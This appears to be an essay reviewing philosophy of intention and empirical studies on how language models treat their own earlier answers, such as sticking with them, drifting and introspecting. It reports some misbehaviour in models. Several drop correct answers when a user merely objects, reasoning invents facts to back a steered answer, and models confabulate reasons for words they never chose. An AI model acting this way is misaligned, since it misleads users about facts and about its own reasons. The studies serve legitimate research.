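The philosopher Michael Bratman gives a more general argument for sticking to decisions. He observes in *Two Faces of Intention* that people often settle in advance on one of several equally attractive options, and that their plans then guide and coordinate their later actions. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which people fill in as they go. Someone who has decided to fly on Friday still has to work out how to get to the airport, but she can rule out a dentist's appointment that morning without reconsidering whether to fly. Other people can also plan around her decision.

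In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman bases the case for stable intentions on people's limited time and attention and their need to coordinate. If people reconsidered every plan at every moment, they would have little time left to carry any of them out. It is therefore reasonable for them to have habits of not reconsidering, and often to follow those habits without deliberating first.

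Bratman also raised the bootstrapping objection. Suppose the customer has no particular reason to visit Lisbon or to stay away, and decides on a whim to go. If her decision were itself a reason to go, her reasons would now favour going, so she ought to go. It is hard to believe that she could make this true just by deciding. The objection looks even stronger for a sampled output, because a random draw of "14C" would create a reason to assign 14C, and a second draw could create a reason to assign 15C.

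But there can be other reasons to keep 14C. The sister has booked the seat beside it, so a change would separate the two travelers or force her to rebook. Going through the seat map again would take time and could at best turn up an equally good seat. The draw led to these reasons only because people acted on it. If the sister had booked nothing and nobody else had made arrangements, the assistant could switch to 15C without harming anyone.

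Mintoff, in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, credits David Gauthier with a condition for keeping a commitment. Under this condition, it is rational to make a commitment, and then to consider only actions compatible with it, if you expect your life to go better that way than if you had made no commitment. The robot in the corridor meets a similar condition, since it expects to take 10 steps with a commitment and 100 with a new draw at every step. Because the comparison is with never having made the commitment, the condition can also favour keeping an agreement when backing out would now be more convenient. A man who agreed to mow his neighbour's lawn in return for help with his roof may be better off overall for having made the agreement, even when he would rather not mow.

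Bratman's point about limited time and attention applies only partly to language models. Rereading the seat map takes a model little computation, although a long stretch of reasoning still takes time and money. His point about coordination applies fully. If a coding agent picks one of two equally good date formats and uses it in forty files, it should use the same format in the forty-first, because mixing formats is likely to cause errors. The model can infer this from the files even if it has lost the reasoning behind its choice.

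### Being led to count on something

The sister would lose out if the seat changed after she had booked, but that doesn't explain why the person who caused her to rely on the seat would owe her anything. T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that breaking a promise wrongs someone because of the expectations the promiser has given them, and that the wrong doesn't depend on a social practice of promising.

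Under Scanlon's principle of fidelity, someone who deliberately assures another person that she will do something must do it, unless the other person releases her or she has a special justification. The principle applies when she knows the other person wants this assurance and both understand what she is doing. A warning or compensation is not enough, because the other person wanted to be sure that she would do it.

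He also defends a weaker principle about preventing losses. If someone has intentionally or negligently led another person to expect her to act in a certain way, and has good reason to believe that person will suffer a significant loss if she doesn't, she must take reasonable steps to prevent that loss. Depending on the case, she might do what the other person expects, warn them in time or compensate them.

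The customer bought the cheaper ticket because she had read "refundable". The principle of fidelity fits her case poorly, because the model may have no intentions and nobody at the airline meant to assure her of a refund on this ticket. The loss principle fits better, because an airline that lets its assistant give this false answer four times in ten has been negligent, whether or not the model had any intentions.

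What the airline owes her under that principle depends on how far she has acted on the assistant's answer. Suppose the ticket costs 200 euros and the flexible, fully refundable one costs 260. If the assistant corrects itself before she pays, she can still buy the flexible ticket, and the airline owes her nothing more. If it corrects itself after she has paid, she has a ticket she would not have bought, but the airline can fix this by letting her switch for the 60-euro difference. If she learns the truth only after cancelling her trip, the airline should pay her the 200 euros she lost, because the flexible ticket would have been refunded.

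Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace object that Scanlon's account of promises is circular. The other person can count on the promiser only if the promiser already has a reason to keep her word, but on Scanlon's account that reason comes from the other person counting on her. The objection is weaker in the customer's case. Airlines usually know their own fare conditions, which gave her an independent reason to rely on the answer.

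### Why these reasons do not support a false belief

Coordination, reliance and the effort of reconsidering are reasons to act, but they don't make it more likely that the ticket is refundable. The assistant can make "Your seat is 14C" true by assigning her that seat, but repeating "refundable" doesn't change the fare conditions.

Reliance affects practical and doxastic commitments differently. The reason to keep a decision grows stronger as more plans rest on it, but a false claim needs correcting more urgently as the customer builds more plans on it. If the assistant stood by "refundable" because the customer had already turned down the flexible ticket, she might book a hotel she couldn't cancel either.

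Thompson sampling also separates action from belief. The diver who has drawn "treasure" swims to the chest as if the treasure were there, but she still gives it a probability of 1/2 until she opens the chest. She should use that probability, not her draw, to judge a bet on the contents. Osband and colleagues found a related difference in their neural network. The majority vote of the branches failed to explore long chains, but it often scored better than any single branch when the program only had to use what it had learned. A customer who asks about her ticket wants the assistant's best estimate. She hasn't agreed to help it explore, and she would bear the loss if it acted on a sampled hypothesis that turned out to be false.

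The false refund statement can therefore call for both correction and compensation. The assistant might write: "Your fare doesn't allow refunds, and I was wrong to say that it did. Because you bought the ticket after I told you it was refundable, the airline will give you your money back." These sentences are consistent because the first withdraws a commitment to a claim's truth and the second makes a commitment to act. The assistant should promise the money only if the airline has authorised it to, and otherwise pass the case to someone who can decide. The payment wouldn't make the original answer true, and another customer with the same fare could not rely on that answer.

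### When the commitment lapses

A commitment kept because other people's plans depend on it ends when those plans no longer do. If the sister cancels her trip, the assistant is free to change the customer's seat, provided the customer has no other reason to want 14C. The robot's commitment to a direction ends when it reaches the exit, and in Thompson sampling the commitment to the drawn hypothesis ends with the episode.

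New information can end a commitment earlier if the gain from switching is greater than the loss. After k steps, the exit behind the robot is 2k steps further away than the one ahead. Suppose the robot has taken three steps when it learns of a queue at the exit ahead. Turning round would add six steps, so a delay equal to eight steps is enough reason to do it, but a delay equal to four is not. The three steps already taken matter only because they changed the distances.

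A habit of not reconsidering can go wrong here because the robot might never notice the queue. Bratman limits his defence of such habits to avoid a version of what J. J. C. Smart called rule-worship, which is following a rule even when breaking it would clearly be better.

Some tasks have no natural end at which to redraw. For these, *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (2022) proposes redrawing with a fixed probability at each step, much like the robot that redraws one time in ten. *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks* (2018) notes that redrawing too often makes the network's training noisier, while redrawing too rarely loses the benefit of random exploration. For Atari games, it recommends keeping a draw for roughly the length of an episode.

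Promises are harder to end than plans. The robot may turn around whenever the other exit becomes better on balance, but an airline that has promised a refund can't drop the promise just because it has found a better use for the money. It must pay unless it has a special justification or the customer releases it from the promise.

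## What experiments show when models read their own earlier answers

Whether a model ought to stand by an earlier answer depends on whether that answer made a choice, such as which seat to book, or stated a fact. In both cases, the earlier answer is only text in the model's context. Experimenters can measure how this text affects the model's next answer by hiding it, replacing it or attributing it to someone else, and comparing the results.

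These experiments can reveal two effects. Reading "refundable" may only make the assistant repeat itself. This amplifies noise, as in the urn, but doesn't change the overall share of false answers. If that share changes, reading the earlier answer has introduced a bias.

### A first answer, visible or hidden

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. In a second turn, the model read an answer from a fictitious adviser, described as another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, and then gave a final answer. The adviser's answer agreed with the model's first answer, contradicted it or was replaced with "xx". The model's own first answer either stayed in the conversation or was also replaced with "xx". They tested each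 question in all 36 combinations of these conditions at a temperature of 1.

The open-weight model Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions and then answered them again, in some cases after receiving advice. It changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When the advice contradicted its first answer, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer.

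Seeing its first answer gave the model no new information about the city, because that answer came from the same question and parameters. Yet seeing it raised the model's confidence, which Kumaran and colleagues calculated from its token probabilities. With no advice and the first answer hidden, the model's confidence in that answer was within 0.001 of the ideal on average, but it was 0.21 too high when the answer was visible.

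A model could produce this pattern by copying its earlier answer without processing the question again. To test this, the researchers asked the model which of two numbers was even, a task it always gets right, and swapped its answer for the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer in 74.5% of cases, but changed its own correct answer in only 8.8%. So it was processing the question again, at least when the question was easy.

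Another possibility is that anything written in the context outweighs what a model has to recall from training. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues invented cities and listed 400 of them with their latitudes in the context. The model still changed its answer less often when that answer was visible (17.2% of cases) than when it was hidden (33.2%). An airline therefore can't assume that its assistant will ignore an earlier answer just because the fare conditions are in the context. However, the invented list was hard to use, and the model got only 76% of these questions right. An earlier answer might matter less if the context contained a short, clear clause about refunds.

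The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to a different language model of similar size. The model then changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference that was not statistically significant. Treating the two sources differently conflicts with Hedden's principle that your own past opinions should count in the same way as other people's. If anything, the model should have given more weight to an answer from another model, which may reflect something new to the model reading it, than to its own earlier answer to the same question, which adds nothing.

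The other models showed the effect too, though each answered fewer questions. Seeing the first answer lowered the rate at which models changed it by 16.7 percentage points in the larger Gemma 3 27B and by 15.3 points in GPT-4o. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, the rate fell from 42.6% to 18.1%, on 150 questions per combination. These figures come from the July 2025 preprint, and a journal version has since appeared.

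Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, also found that models favour options they have already chosen. The bias varied greatly with the wording of the prompt and how much context the agents kept. It was stronger when the agents had the impression of being in control, and may be weaker in larger models. The 13.1% and 32.5% figures therefore apply to one model on one task, not to language models in general.

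### Contradiction counts for too much

Kumaran and colleagues found that contrary advice had too much influence, even though the model stuck firmly to its answer. They compared each change in confidence with the change that Bayes' rule prescribes. When the first answer was hidden, contrary advice changed Gemma 3 12B's confidence by 2.58 times the prescribed amount, while supporting advice changed it by only about 1.1 times the prescribed amount. When the answer was visible, contrary advice still changed it by twice the prescribed amount, after a correction for the boost in confidence from seeing the answer.

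If a model is 0.75 confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time contradicts it, the odds should fall from 3 to 3 × 0.3/0.7, or about 1.29, which is a confidence of 0.56. A drop in confidence 2.58 times as large would take the model to about 0.27, so it would switch to the other answer when it should have kept its original one.

Gemma 3 12B could switch answers even on advice that was no better than chance. When its first answer was hidden and an adviser who was right half the time on two-option questions contradicted it, the model switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77.

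GPT-4o showed both tendencies in an extreme form. It changed a visible answer in 0.7% of cases when it received no advice and in 83.8% when it received contrary advice. If the airline's assistant behaved this way, a customer who only asked again would almost always read "refundable" a second time, while one who objected would usually get a different answer, whether her objection was right or wrong. The adviser in the experiment was a fictitious model, so the rates for a human customer may differ.

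Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may make models defer to others, which could explain why models give too much weight to advice that contradicts their answers. But they point out that simple deference should also make models overrate advice that agrees with their answers, and the models hardly did this. They therefore propose two separate mechanisms, one that makes a model favor its own answer when that answer is visible and one that makes it overreact to contradiction.

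A user's objection can change a model's answer even if it contains no argument. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?" often led Claude to drop its recommended price and adopt one the user had suggested, even an implausible one. ChatGPT revised its recommendations more cautiously.

The customer also cannot rely on the assistant's own description of how sure it is. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) found that the probabilities a model gives to its answers track whether they are correct, while the confidence it states in words is better understood as a sign of how ready it is to commit to an answer. When an assistant writes "I'm certain," it may be indicating only that it is likely to give the same answer again.

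### A forced yes or no

In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, the model gave the first answer itself, so that answer partly reflected what the model had learned about the city. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, removes that connection by writing the first answer himself. The model reads a question such as "Is chess a sport?", then a Yes or No in its own turn, then another question about the same subject, such as "Is chess physically demanding?" The Yes and No versions of the conversation differ only in that one token.

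Armstrong wrote six questions for each of four kinds of subject (activities, foods, animals and social groups) and applied them to 120 subjects in all. Asking every pair in both orders gives 3,600 directed pairs, which he ran on 22 open-weight models with between 0.5 and 73 billion parameters. He measured the effect as a coupling, the difference that the forced answer makes to the log-odds of Yes on the second question:

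coupling = log-odds(Yes | first answer Yes) − log-odds(Yes | first answer No)

If the model gives Yes a probability of 0.7 after a forced Yes and 0.6 after a forced No, the coupling is the difference in log-odds, 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.44. A negative coupling means that a first Yes makes a second Yes less likely than a first No does.

The experimenter chose the first answer, so it carries no information about the model's view of chess. Any shift in the second answer comes from the model reading a word in its own turn. The forced answer moved the probability of a second Yes by an average of 0.06 to 0.22 in 21 of the models, and by 0.71 in Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest.

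Some of the coupling could be a sensible inference, because the main prompt had the model answer as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey. An adult who calls chess a sport is probably more likely to call it demanding, so the forced answer is evidence about the person the model is supposed to imitate. Armstrong also ran an assistant prompt, which is closer to the situation of an airline's assistant, since that assistant isn't playing a randomly selected customer.

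### One direction inside the model

A language model represents each token at each layer as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. For each question, Armstrong subtracted the vector after a forced No from the vector after a forced Yes, and he calls the difference the question's commitment direction. The more similar two questions' commitment directions were, the more positive their coupling tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.85 depending on the model.

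He then averaged the directions over many questions to get one shared direction per model. He removed this direction by setting the model's position along it to a fixed average value over a range of layers, so that Yes and No answers no longer differed there. This left at most 17% of the coupling in every model. Removing a random direction from the instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow instructions) left at least 75%.

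Removing the direction did little harm to general ability in most models when Armstrong left the first token of the text out of the removal. A standard measure of error in predicting ordinary text rose by at most 1.3% in 18 of the 19 instruction-tuned models. But Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B then reversed their answers to about a third or more of questions asked on their own, with no earlier answer to influence them. In these models, the direction also carries a general tendency to say yes or no, so calling it "commitment" is generous, even in the psychological sense of the word.

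The direction's effect on the second answer depends on training. Armstrong pushed each model's state a fixed distance towards Yes and checked whether the second answer also moved towards Yes. In three models trained only to predict text, it moved towards No for 0%, 0% and 21% of questions. In their instruction-tuned versions, it did so for 14%, 49% and 43%, and in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of one of them, for 96%.

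The system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) also mattered in that later version. The coupling was positive for 12% of pairs under the survey prompt and 81% under the assistant prompt. Brandom would expect someone who has asserted that chess is a sport to accept whatever follows from that claim. What follows is the same whether the speaker is a survey respondent or an assistant, so a coupling that reverses with the prompt probably doesn't reflect the claim's implications.

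The experiment is limited because all answers were a single word, Armstrong switched off reasoning in the Qwen3 models, and inserted answers may affect a model differently from sampled ones. G. and Lindsey found that models can sometimes recognise a prefilled response, which gives some reason to take this last possibility seriously. Armstrong also warns that removing the coupling may be undesirable in tasks that need consistency across turns, such as the coding agent's use of one date format across forty files.

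### Answering the same question again and again

An experimenter can also show a model many of its earlier answers, one after another, and track how its probabilities change. The result can be judged against the martingale property, which requires that the model's current probability for an answer equal the average of the probabilities it will give after reading more of its own answers. The probability may rise or fall in a particular run, but the changes must average to zero across runs. Similarly, someone who knows that she will on average be more confident tomorrow, after learning nothing except her own guesses, should already be more confident today.

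The urn has this property. With a starting probability of 0.4 for "refundable" and a strength of 1, the probability that the second answer is "refundable" is 0.7 if the first answer is "refundable" and 0.2 if it isn't. The weighted average is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4, the same as the starting probability.

Falck and co-authors tested language models for the martingale property in 2024. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that Falck's team found violations on artificial tasks such as generating random numbers and concluded that language models are not in general Bayesian. Kim and colleagues tested whether the same holds for ordinary multiple-choice questions. They asked two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, to answer one question many times in a row, one letter per line, with all the earlier letters in the context. Because only a few letters were possible,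 they could read the exact probability of each instead of estimating it from samples.

On a question from a commonsense test, Llama-3.1-8B's average probabilities drifted noticeably over roughly the first five answers and then stabilized. The early drift violates the martingale property. Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary for the property but doesn't prove that a model has it.

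They suggest that a longer list of answers gives the model a summary of its own uncertainty. If this is right, the model should settle faster when it starts with such a summary. They therefore collected a few answers to the question in separate conversations and put them in the prompt as seeds. With five seeds, most of the early drift disappeared. Seeds also made a large difference to the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, given here in per cent:

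| Test | Asked once | Repeated, no seeds | Repeated, one seed | Repeated, five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyMMLU (general knowledge) | 61.2 | 46.0 | 59.2 | 61.2 |
| AI2-ARC (school science) | 80.5 | 62.6 | 77.8 | 80.7 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 78.0 | 50.0 | 74.0 | 78.0 |

Without seeds, the model's accuracy fell by 15 to 28 percentage points. Reading its own answers may not be the only cause, because a request for a long column of letters is unusual and might lower accuracy from the first line. The seeds brought accuracy back to its level when the model was asked once, but not much higher. They were drawn independently, so they gave the model roughly the information an airline would get by asking the question in several fresh contexts.

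Kim and colleagues also trained the models to make their early probabilities match their later ones. This reduced the drift further, but didn't reliably make the probabilities better at predicting whether an answer was right. A model could, for example, keep giving a high probability that the ticket is refundable when it isn't.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Concern about models building on their own errors is older than these experiments. In 2023, Zhang and co-authors described how hallucinations snowball, where one false statement leads a model to make more. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a similar effect in long, simple tasks and called it self-conditioning.

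Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In every turn, the user named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. The growing length of the text could have been the only cause, so the researchers rewrote the history. They gave the models 100 earlier turns in which a chosen share of the totals was wrong, and scored each new turn only on whether the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

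Models made more new errors when the history contained more errors. This happened even in models with over 200 billion parameters, including Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. Prompting models to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem, but removing earlier turns from the context reduced it.

Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering, however, were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when none was, provided reasoning was switched on. Asking a model without this training to write out its steps did not have the same effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to get the task right instead of continuing the pattern of the earlier text, or that removing earlier reasoning from the context may have made each turn more independent. The models' written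 reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers.

If the second explanation is correct, newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic that keep their earlier reasoning by default may not have the same protection. Kumaran and colleagues' result for o1-preview is another reason for caution, since that model reasons before answering and still favoured its visible answer. The tasks may explain the difference. A model can redo an addition from the numbers in its context, but reasoning won't supply a latitude it can't recall. If this explanation is right, which neither experiment tested directly, reasoning would protect the airline's customer if the assistant had her fare conditions, but much less if it didn't.

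### Sorting noise from bias

Kumaran and colleagues' cases without advice are the clearest evidence that reading an answer amplifies noise. GPT-4o's second answer differed from its first in 35.2% of cases when the first was hidden and in 0.7% when it was visible. In the urn model, reading past answers multiplies the chance of a contradiction by s/(s + 1), where s is the strength of the starting probabilities. The two rates imply an s of about 0.02, which means the first answer almost fully binds the second. This estimate is rough because a prompt with a blanked-out answer isn't quite the same as a fresh conversation.

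Armstrong's couplings can be positive or negative. If two questions each have a 0.4 chance of a Yes, and a first Yes raises the chance of a second by 0.1 compared with a first No, the variance of the number of Yes answers is 10% higher than with independent answers. The variance is 10% lower if a first Yes lowers the chance by 0.1. Many instruction-tuned models have negative couplings for more than half of the pairs, so reading an earlier answer can also reduce the noise across different questions.

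The extra errors in Sinha and colleagues' long tasks are a bias, because accuracy falls. The excessive weight given to contrary advice is also a bias, because it predictably pushes answers towards whoever objects. The early drift in Kim and colleagues' experiment is a bias by definition, because the martingale property concerns averages. For the same reason, a model could pass the martingale test and still amplify noise. A model that first answers "refundable" 40% of the time and then always repeats its first answer would pass, because its later probability of "refundable" would be 1 in 40% of conversations and 0 in the rest, which still averages 0.4.

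Neither effect was measurable in the Qwen3 models that reasoned before each addition, or in Gemma 3 12B when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model.

An airline can test which of these patterns its assistant follows. It can take past conversations in which a customer asked about refunds twice, generate the second answer many times with the first one visible and many times with it blanked out, and check both sets against the bookings. If seeing the first answer only makes the assistant repeat itself, the share of correct answers will be the same in both sets. A difference would mean that the first answer also affects how often the assistant is correct.

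## Whether a choice or a reason lies behind the statement

With a test like this, the airline could measure how much an earlier answer sways the next one, but not whether a choice or a reason lay behind the earlier answer. People who deny that sampled outputs are commitments often assume that the model decides nothing before it produces the words, and that it can't identify afterwards why it produced them. Researchers have tested both assumptions, and both need qualifying.

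### Twenty questions

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes what happens when a language model has to think of the object. A person would pick something, such as a teapot, and answer every question about it. The model generates each answer to fit the answers already in its context, without having picked an object. Many objects fit at first, and each answer rules some out. If the player gives up and asks what the object was, the model names one that still fits. Some interfaces let the player regenerate that last reply, and the model will then sometimes name a different object that also fits the earlier answers. This couldn't happen if the model had settled on one object at the start.

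A model can therefore answer consistently throughout a game without having any particular object in mind. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a version of the game. The model had to choose a secret noun from a list of 80 to 100 words, and it lost only if one of its answers contradicted an earlier one. Gemini 2.0 Pro avoided contradiction in 95.5% of games, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 91.2% and Flash-Lite in 82.5%. These scores measure consistency, so a model that avoided contradiction without settling on a noun would do as well as one that kept the same noun throughout.

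The difference between them also shrinks as the game goes on. If the list has 100 nouns and each answer rules out half of those left, seven answers leave only one. From then on the object is as definite as the teapot, but the answers determined it, and anyone who reads them can work out what it is.

Shanahan and his co-authors use the game as an analogy for the character a chatbot plays. The model is closer to an improvising actor, whose character takes shape as the scene goes on, than to one who has studied a part in advance. When the airline's customer opens the chat, there may be no fact about whether she is dealing with a clerk who checks the fare conditions or one who guesses.

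They add that this is easy to fix in the game by having the model write the object down, either in a monologue hidden from the player or in code in the visible conversation. Many current models write hidden reasoning before they reply, so the description fits best when a model answers straight away.

### A secret choice that nobody made

Shkolnikov's secret-number game has the same structure. He ran it with ten numbered options on two models with public weights, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. When he asked which option a model had chosen, the answers spread across all ten.

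For comparison, he added a sentence to the context that gave the models a secret choice, such as option 8. The models then assigned about 99.9% of their answer probability to that option. When he asked for the item at that position instead of its number, they answered correctly in all 160 cases. The models can therefore answer consistently with a secret choice when the context contains one.

He also had the program draw an option at random and add it to the conversation. After that, the model's preference followed the drawn option in about 99% of cases. Presumably, the airline's assistant could also report the seat reliably once "14C" is in the context.

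These results cast doubt on an earlier experiment by Luo and co-authors, who interrupted a guessing game at several points to ask a model for its secret. Luo's team took the changing answers as a drift in what the model believed, but the model had sampled a new answer each time it was asked. Shkolnikov got similar changes when there was no secret, and almost none when he had supplied one.

Setting the temperature to zero would make the model name the same number every time, but it wouldn't prove that the model had chosen that number earlier. The final question adds new text to the context, so the model answers from a state that didn't exist when it replied that it was done. The number 7 may become the most likely answer only once the question is added.

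Shkolnikov's argument rules out a choice that differs between runs when the text is the same, but not a choice that the model would make in every run. G. and Lindsey found choices of the second kind when they sampled 50 replies to each of eight requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". In all eight cases, a model trained to follow instructions concentrated on far fewer topics than the same model before that training. The trained model had largely settled on a topic before its first word, so random sampling had little effect on which topic it wrote about.

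How much the answer depends on the random draw therefore varies with the question. When a model chooses between two equally good seats, the answer depends entirely on the draw, but a model with a strong favourite food will name it in nearly every run. The ticket answer, with its 0.6 to 0.4 split, is much closer to the seat choice.

### Drawing the answer that the model ranks lower

In the ticket example, the customer read an answer to which the model had assigned a lower probability than its opposite. Shkolnikov uses the term "selection misattribution" for inferring from an output that the model preferred it. In one of his tests, the context contained an equipment log with seven warnings, and the question was whether the log recorded more than five. He measured the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" before the program sampled either.

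The program sometimes drew the false answer even though the model preferred the true one. Many programs exclude the least likely tokens before they draw, and in most of Shkolnikov's cases this made the false answer impossible. The false answer remained possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and in those cases about one in five sampled replies was false. He then replaced the draw with an outside random selector that had no access to the log. The selector returned the false answer about 53% of the time, so a false report could enter the conversation without the model's preference contributing to it.

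The reply "refundable" is a milder case of the same thing. If there was any preference behind it, it was a weak one for "not refundable", so an auditor who took the reply as the model's view of the ticket would get that view backwards.

### Answers that settle before the wording

Longer replies give the model time to arrive at an answer before it states one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured when this happens. They had Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, answer yes-or-no questions in several lines of text that ended with a verdict. After every token, they calculated

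δ = log P(yes | text so far) − log P(no | text so far)

where each P adds up the probabilities of the wordings that count as that answer. Converting δ back into a probability gives the same ratio of assent to dissent that Hofweber and colleagues propose as a model's credence. The difference is that Zhang's team tracked it through the whole reply.

They count the model as committed from the first token at which its eventual answer leads by at least 2 on this scale (a probability of about 0.88) and keeps the lead until the verdict. They define the "lead" as the number of tokens between that point and the first token at which a reader could tell the answer.

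| Question | Share answered correctly | Average token at which a reader can tell the answer | Average lead in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sum of four numbers even? | 100% | 43 | 17 |
| The same, with a different prompt | 100% | 54 | 20 |
| The same, answered "affirmative" or "negative" | 100% | 41 | 17 |
| Is one sum of two numbers larger than another? | 84% | 37 | 31 |

The model's answer settled well before the model stated it, but usually not before the model began to write. In the first task, the answer settled at around token 26, when the model had written more than half of the text leading up to the verdict, so the working may have produced the answer. When the model compared two sums, its answer settled at around the fifth or sixth token, and this was the task on which it made mistakes. In eight replies, the answer that settled was wrong, and it settled on average 18.6 tokens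 before the model stated it. The measure predicts the answer the model is about to give, whether or not that answer is correct.

Zhang and colleagues generated the replies at a temperature of zero. Their method works only in hindsight, because it needs the final answer to identify the point after which nothing changed. The lead was shorter but still present under a stricter version of the test, and three other small models also showed the effect. When they altered the model's internal state to push δ towards the other answer, the final answer didn't reliably change. They describe δ as a forecast over a fixed set of answers and do not claim that it measures belief.

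Their threshold can be used to measure how unsettled the ticket answer was. After "Your ticket is", the value of δ for "refundable" against "not refundable" is log(0.4/0.6), or −0.41, which is well short of the threshold of 2 in either direction. If the assistant had first written reasoning that raised the probability of "refundable" to 0.99, δ would have been 4.6, and the answer would have been settled before the customer saw any of it. Another run might still have settled on "not refundable".

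### Decisions in the middle of reasoning

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens when a model's output is sampled randomly. Their model, gpt-oss-20b, had to pick up a key, open a locked door and reach a goal in a small grid with walls. At each step it read a text map, wrote out its reasoning at a temperature of 0.7, and moved left, right, up or down. The researchers cut the reasoning off at many points and made the model choose a move immediately, to see which move it favoured at that stage.

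Across 1,276 decisions, the model's probability for the move it would eventually make averaged 0.35 over the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 over the last quarter. An even spread over the four available moves would give 0.25, so little was settled at the start. The model's preferred move changed 6.0 times on average before settling. In the median decision, it settled 49% of the way through the reasoning, so about half of the text came after the last change.

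In 753 of these decisions, the model also stated its move in its reasoning. Its preference had settled before that statement in all but about one case in a thousand, and the median gap was 523 tokens. Someone using the reasoning to find when the model decided would place the decision much too late.

The model seldom corrected a factual error when it changed its preferred move. The researchers asked it six questions about its situation, such as whether it held the key, at various points in its reasoning. Only 14 of the 682 changes of move coincided with a change in whether any of these answers was correct. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and walked into it anyway.

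"Settled" here means only that the preference didn't change again if nobody interfered. Okcu and colleagues then added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was the right move. When the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, the model switched every time. Even at 0.95 or above, it switched in 62.5% of cases, while a neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases overall. Bratman's travellers, who have decided to fly on Friday, don't reconsider just because somebody mentions Thursday. By that standard, the model had formed a weak intention by the middle of its reasoning.

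The written reasoning strongly influenced the move. When the researchers combined the map from one decision with a stretch of reasoning from another, the model gave the move that belonged to the borrowed reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move that belonged to the map only 0.13 to 0.17. Most of their direct edits to the model's internal state had little effect. One edit produced the intended move 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random change of the same size.

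On other tasks, a model may reach its answer before it writes any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a simple probe could read the final answer from the model's internal state before the model wrote its reasoning, and that pushing the state along the direction the probe had found could change the answer. When this made the model answer wrongly, the reasoning it then wrote sometimes invented facts to support the new answer, sometimes drew a conclusion that didn't follow, and often did both. Reasoning probably determines less of the answer when a model can answer a question immediately than when it has to find a route through a maze.

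These findings are compatible with Shkolnikov's argument, because the texts of two runs can diverge long before the answer. An assistant that reasons first may well have decided this customer's case before it told her the answer, but one that immediately gave an answer with a probability of 0.4 had made no decision beforehand.

### Disowning an implanted word

A settled answer would be of limited use to the customer if the model couldn't access it afterwards. The simplest test is whether a model can tell its own words from words someone else inserted into its response. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Claude models a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but prefilled the response with a random, unrelated word, such as "bread". In the next turn, he asked whether the model had meant to say that. It usually replied that the word was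 an accident.

A model could reach this verdict by rereading the conversation and noticing that "bread" doesn't fit. To find out whether it also consulted its earlier internal state, Lindsey altered that state. He recorded the pattern of activity that "bread" produces in the model when somebody asks about bread, and added it to the model's state while it was reading the unrelated sentence, before the prefilled word. The text of the conversation stayed the same, but the model now tended to accept "bread" as its own word.

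Adding the pattern for another word did not have this effect, nor did adding the pattern for "bread" after the prefilled word. The model's verdict therefore depended on its state before the word appeared, which a customer could not see even with the whole transcript.

The experiment also shows that the verdict can easily go wrong. The model had never planned to say "bread", yet it claimed the word and made up a reason for thinking of bread. It gave its reason confidently in one example, but in another it backed away from its explanation, apparently because the explanation was too strange.

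Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words. He tested no model newer than Claude Opus 4.1, and Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly. He stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable. In a related experiment, he told Opus 4.1 that he might add a "thought" to its internal state and asked whether it noticed one. At the best setting, it detected and named the added concept in about 20% of trials, and it gave no false alarms in 100 trials where he added nothing.

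It may also be easier for a model to detect that something has changed than to identify what changed. In a similar experiment on Qwen 235B, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that "apple" made up over 85% of the wrong guesses about the added concept at some settings. Llama 405B guessed "apple" much less often. An earlier version of the paper treated a gap between a model's reports about itself and its reports about others as evidence of direct access to internal states, but the researchers have since lost confidence in that interpretation.

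### How a model reacts to its own text

Models also treat their own writing differently when nobody asks them about it. G. and Lindsey measured this by entropy, which describes how spread out the next-token probabilities are:

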